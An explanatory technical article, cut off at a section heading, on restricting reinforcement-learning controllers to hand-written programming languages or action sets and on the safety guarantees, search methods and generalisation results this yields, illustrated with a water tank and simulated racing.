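# Restricting a learned controller to a human-designed language or action set: what it guarantees for safety

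## What it means to restrict a controller's hypothesis space

A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A thermostat's rule is short enough for an engineer to write by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the rule, usually by trial and error, and nobody knows beforehand which rule it will find. A designer can reduce that uncertainty by writing a small programming language, or a short list of actions, and limiting the algorithm to controllers that fit it. The method draws on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) and control engineering. It is useful for safety because if every candidate controller avoids a particular accident, whichever one the algorithm selects will avoid it too.

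### Controllers, reward and the hypothesis space

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and a scoring rule returns a number, called the reward. Training searches for the controller that collects the most reward over time. For example, a controller might manage a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a minute, it reads the water level and sets a pump to add 0, 5 or 10 litres a minute. People may draw water at any time. A designer who wants to keep the tank well stocked might award one point for each minute in which it holds at least 50 litres.

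The hypothesis space is the set of all controllers that the learning process could return. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, call this set Π and define the learning problem as finding the policy π in Π with the highest expected total reward. Π may be the set of controllers given by every setting of the weights in a fixed neural network architecture, or the set of programs in some language. Every learner therefore has a limited hypothesis space, but with a hand-written language, a person chose the limits on purpose and can describe them.

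That choice affects the result even where safety is not at stake. Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2024), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a learner that sees the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) and returns the shortest formula that fits. If the grammar makes x² shorter to write than 2x, the learner returns x², which gives 16 at x = 4 when the right answer is 8. A grammar that makes straight lines shorter fixes the error. Krogmeier and Madhusudan note that researchers usually design such languages by hand for each application.

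### Observations, programs and actions

A designer can restrict what the controller may observe, what form its program may take, and which actions it may output. A grammar is a set of rules that says which programs are well formed, and it can fix all of these at once. Here is one for the tank, where the vertical bar means "or":

```
program ::= if level < c then add a else add b
c       ::= 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90
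a, b    ::= 0 | 5 | 10
```

The grammar and the meanings of its symbols together form a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. The designer supplies its primitives, the basic pieces that programs combine: the sensor reading "level", the comparison and the operation "add". Its action vocabulary, the fixed list of actions a controller may choose from, has three entries. The first line on its own is a sketch, a partly written program whose gaps the learner fills. Nine values of c, three of a and three of b give 81 programs.

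Programs in this language cannot behave differently at night because they cannot read a clock. Restricting observations in this way rules out whole families of behaviour, including useful ones. Rajabpour and colleagues note that in Karel, a language for steering a robot around a grid, perception functions define what the robot can observe. One such function tests whether the square ahead is clear. The designer uses knowledge of the domain to choose which observations to include. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, builds its perceptions from concepts that people use to describe scheduling problems.

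For the form of the program, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, use a grammar hardly longer than the tank's. A program is either an action or "if B then A else E", where A is an action, E is another program, and B tests whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero. One program that their method found balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard test called CartPole, and earns the maximum score of 500:

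```
if (-0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0)
then Left else Right
```

People fixed the shape of the condition and the two actions; the learning found the five numbers and settled on a single test.

A restricted hypothesis space can still be large. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wrote a sketch for driving a simulated racing car. The sketch requires the program to switch between PID controllers, which use a standard feedback formula based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It leaves open the coefficients, the switching conditions and the number of branches, so the set of possible programs is unbounded. The search returned an acceleration program that reads two of the 29 available sensors. Simplicity mainly helps the search, and *Synthesizing Reactive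 Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) gives the smaller number of possible programs as one reason to keep its language simple.

Action sets vary in how much each action does. Karel has five small actions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, each action selects a complete scheduling rule, so the learned program only determines which rule to apply when.

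### Guarantee by construction

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, normally starts from one finished system. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe its inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. The verifier answers yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a run of the system that breaks the property. A guarantee by construction makes the same kind of claim about a whole hypothesis space:

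for every π in Π, every E in ℰ and every τ in Traj(π, E): τ ⊨ φ

Here φ is the specification, the formal statement of what the controller must or must not do. ℰ is the environment model, the set of all environments the proof covers. Traj(π, E) is the set of all trajectories, or full records of states and actions, that policy π can produce in environment E. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". For the tank, φ is the requirement that the level never passes 100 litres. ℰ covers every pattern of withdrawals, including none, under the assumptions that the gauge is exact and that water enters only through the pump.

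The full set of 81 programs has no such guarantee. The programs with a = b = 10 pump at full rate whatever the level. They collect at least as many points as any other program, because overflow doesn't affect the score, and they flood the floor as soon as people stop drawing water.

Requiring b = 0 leaves 27 programs. With any of them, if the level is at most 100 at the start of a minute, it is at most 100 at the end of that minute and every later one. When the level is below c, which is at most 90, the pump adds at most 10, so the level stays below 100. When the level is at or above c, the pump adds nothing. Withdrawals only lower the level. This holds whichever c and a the training picks, and whether or not the training went well.

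Nine of the 27 programs have a = 0, so they never overflow the tank but also never add anything to it. Another eight have c at 40 or below and can never bring the level to 50 litres from an empty start. So 17 of the 27 safe programs never earn a point if the tank starts empty, and learning still has to find one of the other ten to produce a useful controller.

How many harmless programs the restriction excludes depends on the environment model. If the tank may start full, each of the 54 excluded programs overflows it at once when nobody draws water. If it always starts empty, 18 of the 54 are harmless, because with a = 0 the level stays at zero whatever b is. In the terms of Junges, Jansen and colleagues' *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), a set of permitted policies is safe if all its members meet the specification, and maximal if no policy outside it does.

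Tanks are a common example in verification, and other work places the restriction elsewhere. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), the controller picks a flow once per interval of length ε, and the model checks that the flow is at most (M − x)/ε, where M is the maximum level and x is the current level. This limit is the fastest rate that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision. In *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025) leave the inflow and outflow rates unspecified and compute the conditions on them under which overflow is impossible. If the alarm level is no higher than the overflow level, their formulas reduce to the single requirement that outflow at least match inflow above the alarm level. The outflow of the 100-litre tank may be zero, so this requirement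 forces b = 0 for that tank.

### Safe parts and safe wholes

A controller restricted to actions that each belong to some safe policy can still be unsafe. Junges and colleagues give an example in which a system chooses a or b in one state and c or d in another, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. Choosing a and then c reaches the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Each of the four actions appears in a safe combination, so a designer who permits every action that a safe policy uses in each state also permits a followed by c. To guarantee safety, the designer must either exclude a safe policy or keep track of combinations, and the number of minimal conflicting combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

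In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated quadcopter a fixed table of feedback settings, each of which keeps the craft stable, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses among them. They compared it with a policy that picks settings at random, over 40 simulated flights each. Neither policy had any violations. The trained policy averaged a reward of −1,873 and 27 switches between settings per flight, compared with −2,353 and 987 for the random policy. The safety came from the table, as it should with a guarantee by construction, and training improved the performance.

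The proof is weaker than the result, though, because it covers each setting separately and the safe region it constructs has a different shape for each. A policy that switches between settings needs a single region that all of them preserve, and the theorem does not provide one. The evidence for switching therefore comes from the simulated flights.

### Proofs about one policy, and estimates

A proof about a hypothesis space holds before training starts. The alternative is to train first and then verify the resulting policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) does this with an unusual kind of learner, a large language model that writes all the weights of a small neural network from a description of the task. A model checker, a program that examines every state a mathematical model can reach, then computes the probability that the finished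 policy meets the requirement. For a fuel-reserve rule, the pipeline produced a satisfying policy in all six runs. In one run, a repair step made the policy violate the rule, and a second repair, guided by the model checker, corrected it. Within the model, the check reliably catches a bad policy, but the result applies only to the policy checked, so any change to the weights requires a new check.

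Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) show in *SafeAdapt* that safety can be guaranteed in advance without a programming language. They start with a safe neural network and compute a box around its weights. Every network inside that box picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. Later training can use any algorithm, as long as it clips each update back into the box. The designer supplies a function that labels state–action pairs as safe or unsafe, and the guarantee depends on those labels being correct.

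A statistical estimate is based on observed runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention. Its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. The estimate may no longer apply if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A proof also depends on conditions, but these are written into the environment model.

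A controller can be guaranteed to meet a specification that includes a probability. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, calls a policy uniformly safe if its chance of any violation is at most η in every environment that is plausible at the outset. Hard safety, as in the tank, is the case η = 0. Requiring safety in every plausible environment can limit what a controller learns, as Saligrama shows for a machine that may be healthy or worn. Each command earns reward, and on a worn machine it also uses up a limited heat margin. Harder use reveals more about the machine's condition, but a controller that must be safe in both cases can use the machine only as hard as a worn one could bear. This limits the total evidence it can gather, however long it runs, while the evidence it needs before treating the machine as healthy grows with the length of the run. On a healthy machine,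 the reward it loses compared with a controller that knew the machine's condition therefore grows in proportion to the running time.

### Safety, or risk in a new place?

The proof that the tank will not overflow holds however the controller is trained, but it depends on the designer's assumptions and specification. Rain could fall into the tank, the pump could deliver 12 litres when the program commands 10, or the gauge could report an old level. The specification covers only overflow, so a controller that leaves the town without water satisfies it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold in the real world. Here it contains the pump, the gauge, the list of ways water can enter, and the choice of overflow as the thing to prevent. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) therefore recommends including the environment in the statement of the proof, so that its assumptions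 are explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and *Sciduction* (2012) notes that specifications are rarely complete and that a mistaken environment model can hide bugs.

Short action lists raise the same problem. The game language in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors* has a single "use" action, whose effect depends on code attached to the object the character uses. That code can be made to do more without enlarging the policy language.

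Restricting a controller in this way can move risk into the choice of grammar, sensors and model instead of removing it. This happens in the tank, but the restriction is still useful because the requirement b = 0 replaces a question about the outcome of training with questions about a pump and a gauge, which an engineer can answer before training begins. A car in rush-hour traffic is a much harder case. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables its environment model would need.

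## How a controller is learned inside a hand-written language

A computer can score all 81 programs in the water-tank language and keep the best, but few languages are that small. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses Karel programs of up to 44 symbols, and the racing-car sketch allows an unlimited number of programs. In languages this large, a learner can try only a tiny share of the programs, so the controller it returns depends on the search algorithm as well as the language.

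### Why program search is hard

Most reinforcement learning trains neural networks by gradients. A network's behaviour changes smoothly as its weights change, so an algorithm can calculate which small adjustment to each weight would raise the expected reward. A program's structure, however, changes in discrete steps, such as adding or removing an "if", and a single step can turn a useless program into a good one.

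Suppose the tank starts empty and nobody draws water. The program "if level < 40 then add 10 else add 0" stops filling at 40 litres, 10 litres below the level that earns points. If the threshold is 50 instead, the program earns a point almost every minute. Thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 also earn nothing, so comparing their scores with the score for 40 doesn't show that a higher threshold is better.

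Each comparison also takes time, because the computer has to run a racing program round the track to score it. Some of that time is wasted on programs that are written differently but do the same thing, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". Trivedi and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem program aliasing. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses type rules to reject some programs before they are run, such as one that adds a number to a true-or-false value. Even with these rules, one round of search with expressions five levels deep took about as many program evaluations in its tests as twenty rounds at four levels.

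### Neurally Directed Program Search

In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained a neural network and then searched for a program that imitated it. They called the method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) and tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the controller set the steering and acceleration.

Each PID controller in their sketch pushes a sensor reading towards a target, and the error is the target minus the reading. Its output is

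c₁·P + c₂·I + c₃·D

where P (proportional) is the present error, I (integral) is the sum of recent errors, here the last five, and D (derivative) is the change in the error since the previous reading. In steering, the target is the centre line. P turns the car back more sharply the further it has strayed, I corrects a drift that persists, and D eases the correction when the car is already on its way back.

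The search runs as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive, by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Run the network for a lap and record the sensor readings and its action at each moment.
3. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and act much as the network does. Race them all and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Race the current program for a lap. For each moment of that lap, compute what the network would have done, and add the answer to the records.
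5. Write variants of the current program by deleting some of its parts and regrowing them from the sketch's rules, with the constants left blank. These are the program templates. Shorter ones come first.
6. Fit the constants of each template so that its actions match the network's as closely as possible, and keep the closest match.
7. Race the new program. If it earns more reward than the last one, return to step 4. Otherwise stop and output the last one.

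The measure of closeness in step 6 is

d(N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over every history h in the records

where N(h) is the network's action after the sensor history h and e(h) is the program's. To fit the constants, Verma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the constants tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones to try. Imitation makes the search easier because the records grade every action separately, whereas the reward for a lap is one total for thousands of actions.

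A half-finished program may steer the car towards a wall. The network never does that, so its laps contain no example of how to recover. Step 4 fills this gap by adding the states that the program itself reaches. The idea comes from an earlier imitation method called DAgger.

On Aalborg, the harder of two tracks, the search returned this acceleration program, in slightly simplified notation:

```
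if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97*P + 0.01*I + 48.79*D    (sensor RPM, target 0.44)
else 3.97*P + 0.01*I + 48.79*D    (sensor RPM, target 0.40)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed. The coefficients are the same in both branches, so the program amounts to one PID controller that aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is very close to the centre line. The steering program is a single PID controller that aims for a TrackPos of zero. Both programs are short enough for standard tools to prove bounds on their output.

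### What each part contributed, and what the program cost

Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment with one part of the method missing each time (an ablation). Each search had twelve hours. The times below are averages over a three-lap race, in minutes and seconds.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
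| Program, no "if" allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program, no network to imitate | 2:07.09 | none found |
| Program, no added states (step 4) | none found | none found |
| Program, no sketch | none found | none found |

Without the sketch, the search was still restricted to a hand-written language with arithmetic, conditions and access to past sensor readings. Nothing in that language favoured PID control, and no program completed a lap on either track. With the sketch but no "if", a plain PID controller did nearly as well as the full method. Most of the driving skill therefore came from the PID formula, which control engineers had known for decades and the designer had put into the sketch.

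The program was slower than the network by 13% on the easier track and 45% on Aalborg. It also steered much more gently, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in its steering actions on Aalborg, against 0.90 for the network. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that slow driving also explained why the program coped better with new tracks. When they halved the weight of the speed term in the reward, only four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg. Those four averaged 2:24 a lap, which was much slower than the original network but still faster than the program.

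Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the performance loss again with 25 training runs per track. They also tested VIPER, a method that imitates a network with a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that ends in an action. On Aalborg the median best lap was 101 seconds for the network, 111 for VIPER's decision tree and 163 for the NDPS program. The performance lost to a restriction therefore varies a great deal with the language, and a language of decision trees constrains the driving much less than one built from PID controllers.

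The imitating programs also reproduced the network's failures. On each of the five tracks, NDPS, VIPER and the network they copied crashed in the same share of runs, from 24% on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest.

### Alternating between network and program

NDPS trains its network once, without accounting for what a program can imitate. Verma, Le and colleagues' own method, PROPEL, alternates between training a network and finding a program. It starts from a program π and trains a neural network f to correct it. The combined controller outputs π(s) + λf(s) in state s, where λ is a small number that limits the correction, so the controller stays close to a program the language can express. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the combined controller, much as NDPS does, and trains a new correction for that program.

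They proved a bound on how well this works. If J(π) is the expected cost of a program, π* is the best program in the language and π₁ to π_T are the programs from T rounds, then on average

(1/T) Σ J(π_t) − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their bias, and ε is the error made in turning the combined controller back into a program. Errors don't accumulate over successive rounds. The proof assumes that the cost function is convex, meaning that the cost of a blend of two controllers is never higher than the average of their costs. Driving can violate this assumption. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two steering commands drives it into the obstacle.

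PROPEL did better than NDPS in the simulator. Its programs lapped Aalborg in 147 seconds and crashed in three of 25 runs, compared with ten of 25 for NDPS. PROPEL's programs also completed the two hardest tracks, where most of the networks crashed. But PROPEL started from a simple PID controller that Verma, Le and colleagues had written by hand. When they started it from a trained network instead, it failed on several tracks.

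That hand-written controller was slow, taking 244 seconds a lap on Aalborg, but it never crashed on any of the five tracks. After training, the programs were between 36% and 70% quicker, but they crashed in one to four runs out of 25, depending on the track. All of them were legal programs in the restricted language, so the restriction alone did not prevent crashes.

### Searching with vectors, or by direct edits

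Trivedi and colleagues tried to make program space smooth. Their method, LEAPS, generates 50,000 random Karel programs and uses most of them to train two neural networks. An encoder turns a program into a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder turns the vector back into a program. Training rewards the two networks for reproducing both the program's text and its behaviour, so that programs that act alike end up close together even if their text differs. A third network, trained to predict the program's actions from its vector, strengthens this effect.

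To solve a task, LEAPS samples a batch of vectors from a latent space, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and moves the next batch towards the vectors that scored best. It doesn't need a network that can already do the task.

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether searching a latent space works better than hill climbing on the programs themselves. Their hill climber starts from a random program and generates 250 neighbours, each made by deleting a random part of the program and regrowing it from the grammar. It moves to a neighbour that scores higher, or restarts from a new random program if none does. With a budget of a million program evaluations, this method matched or beat LEAPS and two other latent-space searches on all ten Karel tasks.

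The clearest difference came on a task called DoorKey, where the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal inside. All three latent-space methods stopped at 0.50 because they had found programs that pick up the marker, and no nearby program did better. Hill climbing averaged 0.84. Carvalho and colleagues found that the latent space did contain programs that score above 0.5, but the search had failed to reach them.

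Both methods also worked within limits that the Karel grammar doesn't impose. A program could have at most 45 symbols, at most six chained statements and a syntax tree at most four levels high. Search settings like these shrink the hypothesis space, just as the grammar does.

### State machines, gradients and language models

Simple if-then programs struggle with behaviour that repeats. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) learned state machines instead. A state machine is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and it changes mode when a condition holds. In a machine that gets a car out of a tight parking space, one mode drives forward and left until the car in front is too close, another drives back and right, and the machine alternates between them as often as needed. During training, according to Rajabpour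 and colleagues, a teacher looks for high-reward action sequences that the current state machine could nearly reproduce, and the state machine is then refitted to them. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) puts a whole readable program in each mode.

Another group of methods makes the program itself differentiable, so that gradients work after all. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, replace "if B then C else E" with a blend:

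σ(B)·C + (1 − σ(B))·E

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as B goes from very negative to very positive, so both branches contribute to the action. The method blends grammar rules in the same way, giving every permitted rule a weight at each point where the program could grow. Training adjusts these weights along with the constants. At the end, the method keeps the most heavily weighted rule at each point and trains the constants of the resulting program again. No neural network has to learn the task first. However, the computation grows quickly with depth. With k grammar rules, at most m gaps in each rule and a depth of d, running the blended program can take on the order of (km)^d operations.

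Until the final step, the controller is not a program in the language, so a guarantee about the language does not cover it. For example, the tank program "if level < 90 then add 10 else add 0" can never cause an overflow. In its blended form, with B equal to 90 minus the level, the pump never fully switches off. Its flow shrinks as the water rises, but if nobody draws water, the tank passes 100 litres after about 36 hours.

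Going back to a real program restores the guarantee but can ruin the performance. Hu and colleagues found this when they tested Qiu and Zhu's method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The blended controller scored 363. The program extracted from it scored −506, and further training brought it up only to −224. Their own method, DiPRL, adds a penalty during training on the entropy of the program structure, a measure of how widely the weight is spread over alternative structures. If the entropy is at most ε by the end, then extracting a single program discards at most a fraction ε of the weight and changes the expected total reward by at most

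Δε / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest difference in value between the discarded and the retained structures, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. DiPRL's final program scored 220 in the maze, where a standard neural network method scored −657. On that task the restricted language was no handicap. On simpler tasks the network usually kept a small lead, such as 283 to 260 in a lunar-landing game.

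Language models are a newer source of candidate programs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) uses one to guide the search for Karel programs. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) combine a language model with evolutionary search, which keeps the candidates that score well and produces new versions of them. A language model can easily write code that breaks the designer's grammar, so to enforce the restriction, a parser has to check each program and reject any that break it.

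### Which languages can express the best controller

A search can find only controllers that the language can express. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) proved some of the first results on when a language is expressive enough. They studied a square map divided into convex regions, each allowing travel only in certain directions, such as right and up. The controller must get from a starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible.

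The simplest language considered assigns one action to each region. That is enough for some maps, including one where the path spirals in towards the target. On another map, the shortest path crosses the same triangular region twice, going right the first time and left the second. This requires two different actions in one region, so no program in this language can follow a shortest path on that map.

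Shabadi and colleagues' richer language uses subgoals. A program is a sequence of loops, each repeating a set of instructions until the controller reaches a particular edge between regions. Each instruction specifies the controller's current edge, the stretch of edge to aim for next, and which end of that stretch to prefer. They proved that whenever the target is reachable, some program in this language follows a shortest path, and that the program's length is at most on the order of n⁴ for a map with n regions.

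The n⁴ comes from counting. A map with n regions has at most n² edges, and the program needs at most one loop for each edge. By the time of the m-th loop the path has visited only m different edges, and each of them needs at most 12 instructions, so the total is at most

12·(1 + 2 + … + n²) = 6n²(n² + 1)

For the spiral map, which has five regions, this gives a bound of 3,900 instructions. The map's program takes 11 lines, so the bound can be very loose.

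These results cover flat, fully known maps with no randomness. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable. The proof also constructs its program from a complete map, working backwards from the target, so it doesn't show how a learner would find such a program by trial and error. It does show that a modest addition to a language, in this case loops with subgoals, can determine whether the language includes the best controller. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in DiPRL, whose language has "if" but no loops. When the best strategy needs a loop, their method may settle on a readable but second-best program.

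### What follows for safety

These algorithms search for programs that earn high reward or closely match a network that was itself trained on reward, not for safe programs, so safety has to come from the language. The racing sketch was designed to make good driving easy to find. A program that steers into a wall can still fit the sketch, and Verma and colleagues note that the search may return one. Designing a sketch that makes learning work takes much of the designer's knowledge of the task, and designing one that rules out accidents is a separate problem.

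The restriction also guarantees little about behavior during training. NDPS and PROPEL both let unrestricted networks drive, and the gradient methods run blended controllers that belong to no language. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine the learning phase would need some other protection.

A language that is too small excludes good controllers as well as bad ones, and a designer can't tell from a poor result whether the language or the search is to blame. In the CartPole balancing task, the best program from NDPS averaged 183 points out of 200, below the 195 needed to count as a solution. Eight years later, Hu and colleagues found a program with a single test that balances the pole for the whole of a longer version of the task. So a very short program is enough, and the earlier search either missed it or used a sketch that left it out. A designer who sees only the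 low score may well enlarge the language, and each time this can let in dangerous programs as well as better ones.

In the twelve-hour ablation, the search without the sketch found no program that could finish a lap, even though the larger language contains every program the sketch allows, including the one that laps CG-Speedway-1 in 1:01.56. A search can miss a dangerous program in the same way. If a learner has never returned one, the language may exclude it, or the search may only have been too weak, in which case a better algorithm or a longer run could find it.

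## Whether a smaller space generalises better

A controller generalises if it also works in situations that were not part of its training. One common argument for restriction is that a smaller set of candidate programs is less likely to contain one that does well in training by luck. Statistical theory supports a version of this argument and quantifies it.

### How many test episodes a hypothesis space needs

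Suppose an engineer runs one of the tank programs for n separate days, each with a random pattern of water use, and records the share of days on which the tank overflows. That share is the program's measured failure rate. Its true failure rate is the share over an unlimited number of such days. For a single program chosen beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε to

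2·exp(−2nε²)

A learner, however, compares many programs on the same days and keeps the one that did best. The more programs it compares, the likelier it is that one of them simply had easy days. The measured rate therefore has to be close to the true one for every program in the hypothesis space Π at once. The probability that at least one of the |Π| programs is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 2|Π|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for n gives

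n ≥ ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many test episodes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program's measured failure rate is within ε of its true rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same proof for classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label.

For the 81 tank programs with ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(3,240), or about 8.08, and dividing by 0.005 gives 1,617 episodes. A small neural network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings, for which the same formula gives about 22 million episodes.

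| Hypothesis space | Number of controllers | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program, chosen beforehand | 1 | 738 |
| Tank programs with b = 0 | 27 | 1,397 |
| All tank programs | 81 | 1,617 |
| Texts of up to 45 symbols, from a set of 50 | about 3 × 10^76 | about 36,000 |
| Network with 10,000 sixteen-bit weights | 2^160,000 | about 22 million |

The fourth row is roughly the size of the Karel language under the length limit used in its searches. Most of the texts counted are not legal programs, so the true number is lower. Because the formula uses the logarithm of |Π|, testing a huge language can still take relatively few episodes, and cutting a small one to a third of its size saves only 220 episodes.

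An engineer can also avoid needing more episodes for a larger space by fixing the controller after training and then testing it on episodes that played no part in choosing it. 738 episodes are then enough, whether the controller is a program or a network. The size of the space matters when new episodes are impractical to collect and the engineer has to judge the controller by the same runs that selected it.

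An error of five percentage points is large for a safety claim. If the chosen program never failed in any test, Zhao's bound requires only ln(|Π|/δ)/ε episodes, which is 148 for the 81 tank programs at the same ε and δ. But even in a language this small, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 7.4 million episodes without a failure, while the proof for the programs with b = 0 requires no episodes.

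### Why the count is loose for networks

The figure of 22 million doesn't mean the network needs 22 million episodes to generalise. As Zhao notes, many networks have far more weights than training examples, can fit arbitrary labels, and still do well on new data. The formula counts every setting of the weights equally, including those that training would never reach.

A refined version gives each controller π a weight P(π), fixed before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses it to explain why large networks generalise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

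true failure rate of π ≤ measured rate + √( (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If P favours controllers that compress into a small file, a network that compresses well gets a good bound, however many other networks the architecture allows. If the trained network above compressed from 160,000 bits to 2,000, Wilson's formula for P would reduce the number of episodes required from 22 million to about 281,000.

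Researchers have computed useful bounds of this kind for networks with billions of weights. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bounds for language models are useful only if the model is compressed or its weights are coarsely rounded. The bounds may therefore apply to a different network from the one in use.

Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary for generalisation and arguably undesirable, and that it is better to allow every solution but prefer simple ones. In one of Wilson's experiments, an order-15 polynomial with a penalty that grew for higher terms did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of order 2 and order 15 at every training set size. The restricted order-2 model had too few terms to fit the complicated data, and the unpenalised order-15 model overfitted the small samples.

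This argument is strong when the goal is to predict data, but a preference doesn't exclude any program. A learner that merely preferred tank programs with b = 0 could still return the one that always pumps at full rate, because no program earns more points. A designer who wants a guarantee by construction needs the hard restriction, whether or not it improves generalisation.

### What an average leaves out

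All of these bounds apply to the average over the test conditions. Suppose the engineer tests the tank in a busy season, when people draw at least 10 litres every minute. The pump adds at most 10, so none of the 81 programs overflows the tank. Every measured failure rate is zero, which is correct for that season. Then the town empties for a holiday, and the program with a = b = 10 floods the floor. This doesn't contradict the bound, which covered only the busy season.

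Zhao states that such bounds do not cover changed conditions, deliberate attacks or transfer to new tasks. The proof for b = 0 does cover the holiday, because its environment model includes days without withdrawals. Where no such proof exists, the argument for using restricted controllers in new conditions depends on experiments.

### Racing on unseen tracks

In the best-known experiment, Verma and colleagues took racing programs and neural networks that had learned to drive on one track and ran them on four others of similar difficulty. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on every one, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

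The researchers also gave each reading from two sensors, for engine speed and the car's position on the track, a 50% chance of being missing. On the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21. With 90% of the readings missing, the program drove 200 metres and the network 17. The programs therefore also coped better with missing readings, though neither controller was reliable with them.

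Seven years later, Rajabpour and colleagues tested their suspicion that the cause was slow driving. At each moment the reward for driving is

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise drifting off it. Verma and colleagues had used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues halved it for their cautious networks. Average lap times, in minutes and seconds, were as follows, with the share of successful networks that also finished each unseen track in brackets.

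| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages leave out the networks that never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned CG-Speedway-1. Of those, ten finished CG Track 2 and nine finished the other unseen track. All four networks that learned Aalborg transferred to the unseen tracks. A developer can discard a network that fails in training, so the low success rate there mainly makes training less efficient. The three networks that learned CG-Speedway-1 but failed on CG Track 2 are more worrying, because a developer could not have identified them from their training results.

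Changing the reward was thus enough to make most successful networks transfer, without a programming language. But speed may not be the whole explanation, because the program was 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks on CG-Speedway-1 and still finished both unseen tracks every time. Verma and colleagues' results cover only three training runs, however. If each program had had the same ten-in-13 chance as a cautious network, all three would have finished CG Track 2 about 45% of the time. The racing results are too few to show whether the program form added anything.

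### Karel with fewer inputs

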